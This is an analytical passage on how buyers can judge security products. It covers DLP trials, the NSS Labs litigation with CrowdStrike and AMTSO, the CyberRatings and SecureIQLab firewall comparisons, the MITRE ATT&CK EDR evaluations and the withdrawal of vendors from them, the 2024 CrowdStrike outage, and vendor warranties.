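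Luft's 2009 evaluation for the German consultancy ERNW shows how much a trial can uncover. The customer wanted employees to be able to use USB sticks without copying sensitive files to them. Luft tested products from McAfee and Websense, whose suite the evaluation described as one of the market leaders. Luft configured both to block any file containing the word SECRET, and both stopped a plain text file. But both missed a PDF after Luft deleted its first line, which identifies the file type, and a picture with the word in its comment field. McAfee's product monitored only one section of a divided USB drive, and forbidden files it deleted from a disk could still be recovered. Websense's product froze the computer when Luft copied a five-gigabyte file. It also failed to check that it was connected to the company's real DLP server, so an intruder on the local network could intercept its reports,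 including copies of the blocked files.

Luft concentrated on USB devices and did not measure false alarms, so the customer still could not tell how much work either product would create. A trial also reveals only the failures that the tester thinks to test for. If the tester always types card numbers as 16 digits in a row, nobody will discover that the product misses numbers with dots between the groups. Running the product on live traffic does not reveal these failures either, because when it misses a secret that the tester did not plant, there is no alarm to investigate.

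The vendor can restrict a trial as well. *How to Test Your DLP Solution* (2025), by the DLP vendor SearchInform, tells buyers to insist on a trial with every feature and no limits. A large bank can probably get one, but a small firm may lack the bargaining power and the staff to run the tests. Luft published the results, but most buyers have no reason to publish theirs, so the next company has to repeat the work. A vendor that improves its detection will therefore win over the few customers who test, but may gain nothing from the rest.

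## NSS Labs: who pays for tests and who may publish them

NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, sold test results to many buyers, who could use them instead of running their own trials. It tested network firewalls and endpoint products, which protect individual computers and phones. It went to court with some of the vendors whose products it tested. The company closed abruptly in October 2020 and reopened in July 2025.

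### Group tests and the Security Value Map

Bob Walder founded NSS Labs and sold it in 2007 to Vikram Phatak, who ran it until 2018, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). For a group test, the lab chose competing products, tested them at its own expense, and sold the report to vendors and to companies that used or might buy the products. For a private test, a vendor paid the lab to test one product and keep the results confidential.

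NSS Labs summarized its group tests in the Security Value Map, a chart that plotted each product's efficacy against its price per "protected megabit", roughly the cost of protecting one megabit of traffic per second. CyberRatings, a nonprofit that Phatak founded after NSS Labs closed, later used the same format. In its 2024 test, reported in *CyberRatings.org Announces Enterprise Firewall Test Results*, a Sangfor firewall scored 97.48% and cost $1.57 per protected megabit, while a Juniper firewall scored 99.54% and cost $13.74. A buyer could weigh the two extra percentage points against a price almost nine times as high.

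### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

In April 2016 the vendor CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its endpoint product, Falcon, privately. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the work. It objected, for example, that the tests treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). While the two companies were discussing a third round of testing, NSS Labs announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. CrowdStrike asked it to stop, but NSS Labs obtained a copy through a reseller and went ahead.

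NSS Labs planned to present the results on 14 February 2017 at the RSA Conference, a large industry event. Four days earlier, CrowdStrike asked a court to prevent it. The US District Court for the District of Delaware, in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017), refused, and doubted all three of CrowdStrike's claims:

- **Breach of contract.** CrowdStrike argued that the private agreement ruled out a public test. The agreement stopped NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information for one, and the judge was not convinced that it had done so.
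- **Interference with a licence.** CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had induced another company, Constellation, to share Falcon in breach of its licence. The judge found no evidence that NSS Labs knew the terms. In any case, the sharing had already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.
- **Trade secrets.** NSS Labs had attacked the product from outside and recorded how it responded. Its report revealed nothing about how Falcon detected threats.

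The judge also thought NSS Labs' business would be at risk if any vendor could block a report by disputing the method. If the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and buyers would learn how far to trust the lab.

NSS Labs published its results the next day. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* reported that Falcon scored 74.17% while some rivals scored above 99%, although NSS Labs admitted that it had not completed the Falcon test.

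In May 2019 the two companies reached a confidential settlement. NSS Labs withdrew the Falcon results, acknowledged they were inaccurate, and apologised. It conceded that the product "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", so it had marked Falcon down for missing attacks without properly turning on the features meant to stop them. CrowdStrike's lawyers, Tyz Law Group, say in *Injunction & Public Apology* that they later went back to court to enforce the settlement and won an injunction and legal fees.

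Buyers cannot learn from the retraction how good Falcon was in 2017, and outsiders cannot see what NSS Labs received in return for it. But the retraction casts doubt on the judge's hope that public argument would correct a bad test. The judge had noted that products change so quickly that nobody wants old results. For the same reason, a correction after 27 months is useless to anyone who chose a product by the original score.

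### Licence terms that forbid comparisons

CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from letting third parties use its products and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of them. A vendor can use such terms to keep its product out of a lab's comparison, because it can refuse to supply a copy and a customer who lends one breaks the contract. If the terms also cover customers' own comparisons, a company that has tested the product itself cannot safely warn other buyers.

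American law limits these bans. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids form-contract terms that restrict customers from assessing how a product performs. The Delaware judge cited the Act as a sign that the public has an interest in such assessments, but did not rule on whether it voided CrowdStrike's terms. The Act may not cover a company that negotiated its own contract. Even a customer protected by the Act may not want a legal fight with the supplier of its security software.

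### The suit against AMTSO

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO, whose new standard required labs to show vendors a test plan in advance. NSS Labs alleged that vendors had met in San Francisco in February 2017 and agreed to have AMTSO adopt a standard and to refuse to deal with any lab that ignored it. It cited a May 2018 email in which a Symantec employee told AMTSO's members that Symantec would not deal with labs that ignored the standard. It also alleged that the vendors had agreed to use their licences to ban comparative tests.

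According to NSS Labs, a vendor that avoids a test alone attracts suspicion, but in a joint boycott each vendor "is insulated from criticism by being one among many" (quoted by SecurityBrief Asia). This explanation of why vendors would act together resembles Grigg's account of best practice, in which firms avoid blame by doing what other firms do.

CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-to-play" organisation that obtained products by fraud. AMTSO answered that its standard was voluntary and that its members had broken no law by voting to adopt it. It also claimed a partial exemption from antitrust law for bodies that develop standards. The US Department of Justice, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), urged the judge not to presume that AMTSO qualified. The exemption requires a balance of interests, and AMTSO had admitted that it had more vendors than testers as members.

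The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019), left the exemption undecided and dismissed the suit because NSS Labs had not alleged enough facts. NSS Labs had not stated what share of the market the defendants controlled. Nothing in its complaint suggested that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs also could not explain how a voluntary standard had harmed it when it was openly ignoring it.

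The judge allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. The company did so in October 2019 and dropped the case in December, the day before its next response was due, according to Symantec's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini. NSS Labs (2019) said it dropped the case because AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced. AMTSO then asked to recover its legal fees, and the judge refused (Law360, *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*).

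No court therefore decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott. The case also left open whether labs should warn vendors about a test. NSS Labs argued that a warning lets vendors tailor their products to the test. For example, three labs had accused Qihoo 360 of submitting a specially configured product. AMTSO argues that tests are fairer when labs and vendors communicate, and a vendor checking the settings would probably have caught the mistake in the Falcon test. A lab can reduce the risks of both tailored products and wrong settings by letting vendors check the configuration while keeping the attacks secret.

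### The closure

The private equity firm Consecutive quietly took over NSS Labs in October 2019. On 15 October 2020, chief executive Jason Brvenik told staff on a conference call that the company was closing that day. On its website, the company blamed the pandemic. More than 40 people lost their jobs, although the lab had received a government loan of $1 million to $2 million in April to keep its staff, according to Lorek, a local business journalist.

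Walder doubted the official explanation because the lab could test products remotely. Phatak blamed "internal strife" at Consecutive. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020), former employees said the company had been running out of cash before the pandemic, and some thought the antitrust suit had been an expensive mistake.

Investors put $16 million into the lab in 2016 and later pressed it to sell a monitoring service that few companies wanted. Phatak took responsibility for bringing in the investors, which he called a mistake. One former employee told Dark Reading that vendors, who provided most of the revenue, had also begun to find the tests unreliable. Few of these people had seen the lab's accounts, so it is hard to say which problem mattered most.

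### Who pays for a test

NSS Labs charged vendors nothing to take part in a group test, but it depended on them for private work. CrowdStrike was a client in 2016 and the subject of a public test in 2017. A lab in that position may go easy on its clients, or vendors may feel they must become clients to do well. The poor score NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon is inconclusive on both suspicions, because CrowdStrike was a recent client but had already fallen out with the lab.

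A lab that sells subscriptions to buyers has a reason to find the faults they care about. But the money is hard to collect, because a subscriber can pass a report on, and a company that hasn't paid can copy the choice of one that has. Charging for reports also keeps many small companies from reading them.

A lab can instead pay for a test itself and earn the money back later. SecureIQLab pays for its firewall comparison, then sells vendors reprints and the right to display its badges. As with AVLab's certificates, vendors buy these only after a good result, so the lab earns more when more vendors do well. Outside investors can cover the cost for a while, but they expect growth, and at NSS Labs that expectation led the company away from testing.

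CyberRatings is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders to satisfy. It is funded by memberships, report sales and corporate donations, according to Raynovich in *NSS Labs Is Back! And That's a Great Thing*, so its independence depends on who the members and donors are. CyberRatings also relies on a commercial lab. Phatak bought back some of NSS Labs' assets and relaunched it in July 2025 under the ownership of its senior staff. NSS Labs (2025) became CyberRatings' official testing partner, and Phatak and two colleagues hold senior posts at both organisations. The new NSS Labs has no outside investors, but it again sells confidential tests to vendors, and now also to the companies that buy from those vendors.

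### Seven firewalls, with retests

CyberRatings requested the relaunched lab's first big firewall comparison and made the results free to read. Vendors could not pay to be included or left out, according to NSS Labs' *Enterprise Firewall Comparative Test Report* (2025). The lab attacked seven firewalls with 11,311 malware samples and 3,326 exploits, which are attacks that use a flaw in software. It then tried 5,752 ways of disguising attacks, known as evasions. Some evasions take advantage of how computers send long messages, which is in segments that the recipient puts back together. A firewall that reassembles the segments wrongly may not recognise the exploit inside them.

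| Firewall vendor | Malware blocked | Exploits blocked | Resistance to disguised exploits | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | 99.28% | 99.91% | 100% | 99.59% | Recommended |
| Versa | 99.01% | 99.85% | 100% | 99.43% | Recommended |
| Juniper | 98.71% | 99.61% | 100% | 99.16% | Recommended |
| Forcepoint | 99.94% | 99.13% | 100% | 99.53% | Neutral |
| Fortinet | 98.48% | 99.82% | 60% | 79.19% | Caution |
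| Cisco | 77.49% | 92.99% | 40% | 57.34% | Caution |
| Palo Alto | 92.74% | 99.37% | 0% | 46.37% | Caution |

The ratings also take false alarms into account, which probably explains why Forcepoint got only a Neutral. NSS Labs had replaced price with false alarms on its chart, arguing that breaches cost far more than firewalls and that vendors' pricing had become too varied to compare.

The score is the average of the malware and exploit results after a deduction for evasions. Every product resisted disguised malware, so Palo Alto's score is

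½ × (92.74% × 100% + 99.37% × 0%) = 46.37%.

Without the deduction, the firewall would have scored about 96%, so the low score does not mean that it let through more than half of the attacks. NSS Labs calculated the deduction as if attackers had disguised every exploit in a way the firewall misses. If they disguised only one exploit in ten that way, the firewall would still stop about 89% of exploits. NSS Labs was this strict because an attacker who finds one working disguise can reuse it with nearly any exploit. The score is therefore a fair warning about skilled attackers, though it is a poor estimate of what the firewall stops on an ordinary day.

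NSS Labs published the results on 5 November 2025. Fortinet and Palo Alto released updates, and on 25 November NSS Labs retested them and raised both ratings to Recommended. Cisco's rating had not changed. The two fixes are good evidence that a public test can improve protection, at least for customers who install the updates.

The retests used the same method and attacks as the original test, according to *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results*. They show that the vendors had closed the gaps the lab had found, but not that the products had no similar gaps. The repairs also may not last. NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* observes that vendors work hard on stopping evasions for a time, but later engineers neglect that part of the product or break it with new features.

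### Twelve cloud firewalls

SecureIQLab (2026) reported an even wider range in March 2026, with efficacy scores from 36.3% to 98.5% and an average of 66.7%. It installed 12 firewalls on identical rented computers in Amazon's cloud and ran more than 4,500 attacks against them. The products averaged 94.3% for compliance features but only 48.7% against evasions.

Chance cannot explain a gap of 62 points, because the margin of error for a simple detection rate measured on 4,500 attacks is at most about 1.5 points either way. The gap is good evidence that these products, in the versions and settings tested, performed very differently against the lab's attacks, so a buyer should not assume that one cloud firewall is as good as another.

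Smaller differences in score are less reliable. The evasion score is based on 52 techniques, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points around a score of 50%. Two firewalls whose evasion scores differ by ten points may therefore be equally good at stopping evasions.

The spread also doesn't show how many real attacks each firewall would stop, since a customer may face a different mix of attacks. A lab can widen the spread by choosing harder attacks or by deducting more for each failure, as the Palo Alto score shows. SecureIQLab has some interest in a wide spread, since its announcement warned that companies choosing without independent validation were "flying blind". A similar ranking of the same versions by a second lab would be better evidence than a wider spread.

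The results also go out of date quickly. Fortinet and Palo Alto had changed their ratings in under three weeks, but SecureIQLab published the comparison almost five months after it finished testing on 22 October 2025.

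## Endpoint detection and response: the MITRE evaluations

A firewall test can count the attacks a product stops. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is harder to score because it also has to record what happens on a company's computers, flag suspected attacks, and help staff work out what an intruder did. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the US government, has run the best-known public test of EDR products since 2019. The number of vendors taking part fell from 30 in 2022 to 11 in 2025.

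### Actions instead of files

An antivirus lab gives each product a set of malicious files and counts how many it stops. But an intruder in a company's network may need few malicious files, or none. The intruder can log in with a stolen password, look up the network settings with a tool that comes with Windows, and send documents out with an ordinary copying program. Staff do all of these things too, so a product that blocked them would stop people from working. An EDR product has to detect when the actions together look like an intrusion. It is also unclear what counts as a detection, since one product may write a line in a log that nobody reads while another raises an alarm that explains the attack.

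To compare products on this work, testers needed common names for what intruders do. MITRE had already compiled a catalogue of them, called ATT&CK, for its own use. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that MITRE staff imitated known attackers on part of its network while colleagues tried to spot them, and both sides had to describe the same actions. MITRE wrote the first version in 2013 and published the catalogue in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

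A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a procedure is a specific way of carrying out the technique. For example, running the Windows program ipconfig is one procedure for the technique "System Network Configuration Discovery". An attacker can get the same information with a command in PowerShell, a scripting tool. A product that detects ipconfig may miss the PowerShell command, so NetSPI, a security testing company, objects to counting one detected procedure as coverage of the whole technique.

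When attack techniques have shared names, a buyer can ask two vendors whether their products detect the same one, and Strom and colleagues recommend making such comparisons before a purchase. They also warn that covering every technique is unrealistic. If staff often run ipconfig, for example, an alert every time would be excessive, and a record an analyst can check later may be enough.

### How MITRE runs a round

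Earlier tests of security products each had their own process and scoring, which made their results inconsistent, according to MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). MITRE bases each round of its evaluations on real attackers. In 2024 it imitated two ransomware groups and North Korean hackers. For the next round, MITRE (2025) chose Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

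Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how staff prepare an evaluation. Analysts study what is publicly known about the group they plan to imitate and break its methods down into ATT&CK techniques. Developers write tools that imitate those methods and build a network to attack. Other staff work out which traces of the attack a good product should detect.

Vendors volunteer for the test and install their own products on MITRE's network. MITRE announces the attacker beforehand, so Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) calls it a kind of open-book test. According to MITRE, vendors also get a document listing the techniques in scope, but they don't know which ones will come up.

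MITRE spent several days on each vendor in 2024, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. It first ran the attacks to see what the product detected. The vendor then had a day to change the product's configuration, for instance by adding detection rules, before MITRE tested it again. Finally, MITRE ran the protection tests, which measure what the product blocks.

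For each small step of the attack, MITRE records what the product showed. In the rounds up to 2023 it used five categories, which Trend Micro explains. The example in the right-hand column is invented:

| Category | What the product showed | If an intruder copies saved passwords |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that met MITRE's criteria | No usable record |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, without an alert | "A program read this file" |
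| General | An alert that something is suspicious | "Suspicious program" |
| Tactic | An alert that gives the attacker's goal | "Attempt to get passwords" |
| Technique | An alert that gives the attacker's method | "Passwords copied from the browser" |

Sophos, an EDR vendor, notes that the last three categories together make up "analytic coverage", the share of steps at which the product raised some kind of alert.

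MITRE then takes feedback from the vendors and publishes all their results, without scores, rankings or ratings. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* defends this choice by arguing that security teams have different needs. Some want an alert at every step, while others want a full record and few alerts.

### Two winners from the same results

Vendors produce the missing rankings themselves. Suppose that MITRE tested two products on an attack with ten steps and published these invented results:

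| Step | What the intruder does | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gets an employee to open an infected attachment | Technique | Technique |
| 2 | Runs a script | Technique | Technique |
| 3 | Looks up the network settings | Telemetry | None |
| 4 | Searches folders for documents | Telemetry | Technique |
| 5 | Copies saved passwords | Technique | Technique |
| 6 | Logs in to a second computer | General | Technique |
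| 7 | Sets a program to start with Windows | Technique | Technique |
| 8 | Switches off the backups | Tactic | Technique |
| 9 | Packs documents into an archive | Telemetry | None |
| 10 | Encrypts the files | Technique | Technique |

Product A recorded all ten steps and product B only eight, so A's vendor can truthfully advertise the only product that recorded the whole attack. But B identified the technique at eight steps and A at only five, so B's vendor can, also truthfully, advertise the most precise detection. A company whose analysts like to search through records may prefer A, and one with a small team that relies on alerts may prefer B.

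Vendors made a similar pair of claims in 2023. Techzine reports that only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, although CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. Those two companies had counted steps that their products logged without raising an alert.

In the following round, Palo Alto Networks said its product was the first to detect every step at technique level with no delays or configuration changes (*Cortex XDR Delivers Unmatched 100% Detection in MITRE Evals 2024*, 2024). SentinelOne also claimed 100% technique detections without delays, and said its product had raised 88% fewer alerts than the median (Channel Post MEA, *SentinelOne Again Sets the Standard In MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations*, 2024).

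A ranking by MITRE would have made such claims harder to sustain, but MITRE would first have had to decide how much a missed step matters compared with a vague alert. NSS Labs made a similar decision when it deducted heavily for evasions, which largely determined which firewalls came last.

### Forrester's criticism and the 2024 redesign

Forrester, which had ranked DLP products, told buyers not to be impressed by claims of 100%. Its analysts argued that a product should at least detect an imitation of a well-known attacker. They also pointed out that ordinary users perform many ATT&CK techniques, such as opening a command window on a Mac or Linux computer, so a product that raises an alert for every technique may overwhelm its users with false alarms. In Forrester's view, a vendor that claims 100% has probably shown only its favourable results, switched on settings that no customer could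 tolerate, or treated a learning exercise as a contest.

The criticism of unrealistic settings was especially serious for the early rounds, because a vendor could improve its results by making its product raise alerts about almost everything. MITRE responded in 2024 by mixing harmless activity into the attacks and counting false positives. It also published the number of alerts each product raised and the severity the product assigned to them. According to Palo Alto Networks, MITRE dropped the telemetry category too, so vendors could no longer get credit for recording activity without raising an alert.

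The new figures were bad for some products. According to MITRE, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said that certain vendors had detected 100% of the attack steps but had a false positive rate of 90%. Some had a higher false positive rate than detection rate, so in this test their products were more likely to flag a harmless action than a malicious one. An alert from such a product was therefore evidence that the action was harmless. These rates don't predict how often a product would raise false alarms on a customer's network, though, because MITRE chose which harmless actions to include.

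The number of alerts varied even more. Forrester found that a few products showed the whole attack with fewer than ten alerts, but one product raised more than a million alerts across three scenarios. Forrester also estimated what a company would pay to store the alerts if the LockBit ransomware hit 10,000 of its computers. At $0.30 per gigabyte and one kilobyte per alert, the cost ranged from $0.006 to $471.192 across products, which works out to between 2 and 157,064 alerts per computer. Storage is cheap even at the high end, but an analyst who spent ten seconds on each of the 157,064 alerts from a single computer would need more than 430 hours.

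Vendors could be selective with these numbers too. ThreatDown advertised that its product had raised 504 alerts, compared with an average of over 60,520 for the 19 vendors. That average implies a total of about 1.15 million alerts. If Forrester and ThreatDown counted in the same way, the product with over a million alerts accounts for most of that total, and the other 18 averaged at most about 8,300. ThreatDown still raised far fewer alerts than that, but it was mainly comparing itself with the product that raised the most.

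According to Techzine, the redesign backfired. Some vendors chose settings to suit the new criteria, and their products raised alerts on all kinds of background noise, which no customer would want. MITRE's scoring also penalised some products twice for one missed alert, because success at a later step depended on success at an earlier one.

### The 2025 results

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* welcomed most of the changes MITRE made in 2025. The test network was larger and more realistic, and attacks now also went through cloud services. MITRE included computers with no security software, such as a contractor's laptop, and many products missed activity on them. The protection tests recorded whether the product intervened and how far the attacker had got by then.

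In one protection test, every action was harmless, but products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each wrongly blocked at least one. In the detection tests, Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds of alerts per scenario. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised a handful, mostly because their products combined related alerts into one case. MITRE had to drop another protection test because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration.

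Buyers could use these results to distinguish between products with similar headline claims. CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, and Sophos reported no missed steps. But CrowdStrike's product raised few alerts and blocked nothing harmless, whereas Sophos's raised hundreds and blocked harmless activity. To find this out, buyers had to look beyond the vendors' announcements to MITRE's data, which Forrester reports many security staff struggle to interpret.

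SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reported a slight improvement in vendors' advertising. Vendors mostly avoided declaring outright victory, which some had previously done, and claimed 100% only within particular categories.

### From 30 vendors to 11

By then many vendors had left. Techzine gives these figures:

| Round | Vendors | Detection results |
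|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | Average of 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | Average of 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | About two thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | Average of almost 100% |

Results can't be compared from year to year because MITRE changes the attackers and the rules. Techzine considers the 2025 average too high for a difficult test and attributes it partly to weaker vendors leaving. That can't fully explain it, because Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne also left, a year after both had claimed 100%.

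Of the 19 participants that MITRE named in 2024, 11 did not return in 2025. The total fell by only eight because three others joined. Bitdefender, Cisco and Trellix were among those that left, but three other departures drew the most attention because the vendors announced them publicly.

Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June 2025. *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (Selvaraj, 2025) said the company wanted to put all its resources into product innovation and the Secure Future Initiative, its internal security programme. In September, SentinelOne (2025) said it was withdrawing to prioritise customer work and its product plans. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason the same day and listed other tests it still entered. All three companies praised MITRE.

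Clancy accepted that the test took a lot of vendors' time, and gave two other explanations. MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and may have gone too far in 2025. It had also stopped holding an annual forum where it discussed the test's aims with vendors. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the vendor ManageEngine, added that the alert counts and the new cloud attacks required extra preparation.

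Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. CrowdStrike itself took part that year and would soon use the test in its advertising. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, writes that vendors prepare for months and often enter a "MITRE Mode", a version of the product tuned for the test. Chelmo also alleges, without giving a source, that in 2023 many vendors had added a leaked version of MITRE's attack tool to their products' lists of known threats. Chelmo works for Exabeam, whose software analyses data from EDR products.

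Cost and fear of a bad result probably both helped keep Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks out of that round. A vendor that has already advertised a score of 100% can at best advertise it again, while a lower score would help its rivals. These large vendors could surely have afforded to take part, but they may no longer have thought it worth the money. Buyers lost the chance to compare them with the vendors that did take part. MITRE tests only volunteers, so it could not test them without their consent, whereas NSS Labs bought CrowdStrike's product and tested it against the company's wishes.

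### The 2026 round and SE Labs' PIVOT

MITRE tried to win vendors back by inviting them to new forums and, in February 2026, setting up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme. In March, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised in *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) that the next round would have "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". Depending on the detailed rules, a common score could make selective claims harder, and ending vendors' control over results could make MITRE Mode harder to use.

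As of early December 2026, MITRE does not seem to have published the results or a list of participants. It released the results of the two previous rounds around 10 December. Field Effect (2026), which monitors customers' networks for attacks, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations but did not say which one, and MITRE has also run separate evaluations for monitoring services.

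Some of the vendors that left have joined a rival testing programme called PIVOT. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the London lab SE Labs began testing products for it in July. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, CrowdStrike, Sophos and Broadcom are taking part. Microsoft and SentinelOne are not among the vendors named so far.

The design of SE Labs' PIVOT test avoids two of the problems with MITRE's. In *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, SE Labs promises to keep the choice of attackers secret until testing ends, so vendors cannot prepare for a particular group. In a private pilot, it also barred vendors from retuning their products during the test, except through updates that all customers received. The lab measures how far each attacker gets, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before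 publication. SE Labs expects to publish the results for all vendors in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether vendors will accept a bad result more readily than they did at MITRE.

### AV-Comparatives' list of passes

AV-Comparatives, the Austrian antivirus lab, gives buyers a simpler answer. For its 2026 EDR Detection Validation Test, the lab ran a 14-stage attack and judged each product at every stage (AV-Comparatives, 2026). It distinguished between an immediate alert and a record an analyst would have to search for, much as MITRE once did. The lab switched off the products' blocking functions so that they could not end the attack early. It also ran harmless administrative tasks to see how much noise each product made.

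Nine products earned a certificate: Genian Insight E and one each from Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, ESET, Kaspersky, Bitdefender, Sangfor, ManageEngine and G DATA.

AV-Comparatives gives detailed feedback to vendors whose products fail but leaves them off its public list, so a buyer can't tell whether a missing product failed or never entered. Its announcement also did not give the number of entrants. The nine passes would be a real distinction if thirty products had entered, but nine out of ten would suggest an easy test or a very good group of products. AV-Comparatives said that its method left "no cherry-picking", which may be true of the results for a certified product but is not true of the list.

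AV-Comparatives could have disclosed more, as it did in September 2026 for a different endpoint test. It reported in the headline of *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) that 11 of 14 products passed.

Publishing only passes makes it easier to attract vendors, because they risk little by entering. Palo Alto Networks stayed in this test after leaving MITRE's, which publishes everybody's results. But it also joined PIVOT, so it is not simply avoiding public failure. The split between tests hurts buyers, who have hardly any basis for comparing products across the two, because ESET is the only vendor in both MITRE's 2025 results and AV-Comparatives' 2026 list.

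### The CrowdStrike outage

Besides missing attacks and raising false alarms, an EDR product can crash the computers it is meant to protect. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update to its EDR product, Falcon, that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike later explained that the update was a small file of instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. The instructions required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20, so the program tried to read a value that was not there. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because from there it can observe almost everything on the computer. An error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many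 computers that had received it crashed again whenever they started, and staff had to repair them one by one.

MITRE could not have found this fault by testing how well Falcon detected attacks. MITRE watches each product for a few days on a test network, and the outage came from a file that CrowdStrike wrote after the test and sent to customers everywhere at once. A buyer's own trial would have missed the fault for the same reason. Chelmo sensibly recommends checking whether an EDR product slows or crashes computers, but Falcon had worked normally until that morning.

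The relevant evidence is how a vendor releases updates. A buyer can ask whether the vendor installs each update on its own computers first, sends it to a few customers before the rest, and lets customers delay it. After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release such updates in stages and gave customers more control over them. A company that delays an update goes without protection against the newest attacks, so the arrangement that best protects computers from a faulty update is not always the best one against intruders.

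CrowdStrike did not take part in MITRE's 2024 round. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Reddit user who claimed to work for the company and suggested that the test was due to begin shortly after the outage. CrowdStrike returned in 2025 and advertised its 100% detection, but that figure did not measure the risk of another bad update.

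## Warranties and insurance: claims backed by money

A vendor can back its claims with money by promising to pay if its product fails. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) traced 14 such warranties over a decade, including one of up to $1 million that CrowdStrike announced in 2018. An insurer promises more broadly to cover a company's losses from attacks, whichever security products the company uses. The insurer's claims records then show which customers suffered those losses.

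### Why a warranty can signal quality

A dealer who knows that a used car is bad expects a long warranty on it to cost more than the same warranty on a good car. The same should be true of security products. Suppose two vendors each promise $1 million to any customer whose product fails to stop an attack. If the stronger product fails 1% of its customers each year, the warranty costs its vendor an average of $10,000 per customer a year. If the weaker product fails 5%, the average is $50,000. If buyers will pay $30,000 a year more for a product with the warranty, only the stronger product's vendor profits from offering it, so buyers can tell the products apart without testing them.

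Woods and Moore (2020) point out in *Cyber warranties* that warranties have an advantage over certificates, because a vendor pays for certification whether or not the product works, but a warranty costs money only when the product fails. A warranty may even help where vendors don't know how good their products are, since a vendor about to promise $1 million has a reason to find out.

The signal depends on the terms. The table gives the yearly cost per customer for the same two products, assuming that every failure would cost the customer at least $1 million:

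| Terms of the warranty | Strong product | Weak product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1,000,000, no exclusions | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Pays $1,000,000, excludes nine in ten failures | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Pays $50,000, excludes nine in ten failures | $50 | $250 | $200 |

Under the last set of terms, the weak vendor can also offer the warranty and treat the $250 as an advertising cost. A well-chosen exclusion can remove the difference in cost between the two vendors. If all of the weak product's extra failures involve stolen passwords, and the warranty excludes such failures, the warranty costs each vendor $10,000.

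### What 15 warranties covered

Woods and Moore searched the web for warranties on security products and analysed the terms of 15. Ten promised only to repair or replace a defective product, so they paid nothing towards the cost of an attack. The other five paid for some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million depending on the customer's size. Four covered costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one covered only ransom payments. None of the 15 covered regulators' fines or claims by other people harmed in the breach.

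The five broader warranties had very different exclusions. A backup provider would not pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A company that reviewed source code would not pay if the attacker used a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring service paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled and patient intruders. Woods and Moore thought the code reviewer's exclusion was reasonable but the monitoring service's was strange, because ordinary attacks should be easier to detect.

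Most contracts also gave customers vague duties, such as proper maintenance, which leave room for a dispute after a breach. A few contracts were precise. For example, one vendor would pay only if the customer gave up the right to change the product's settings.

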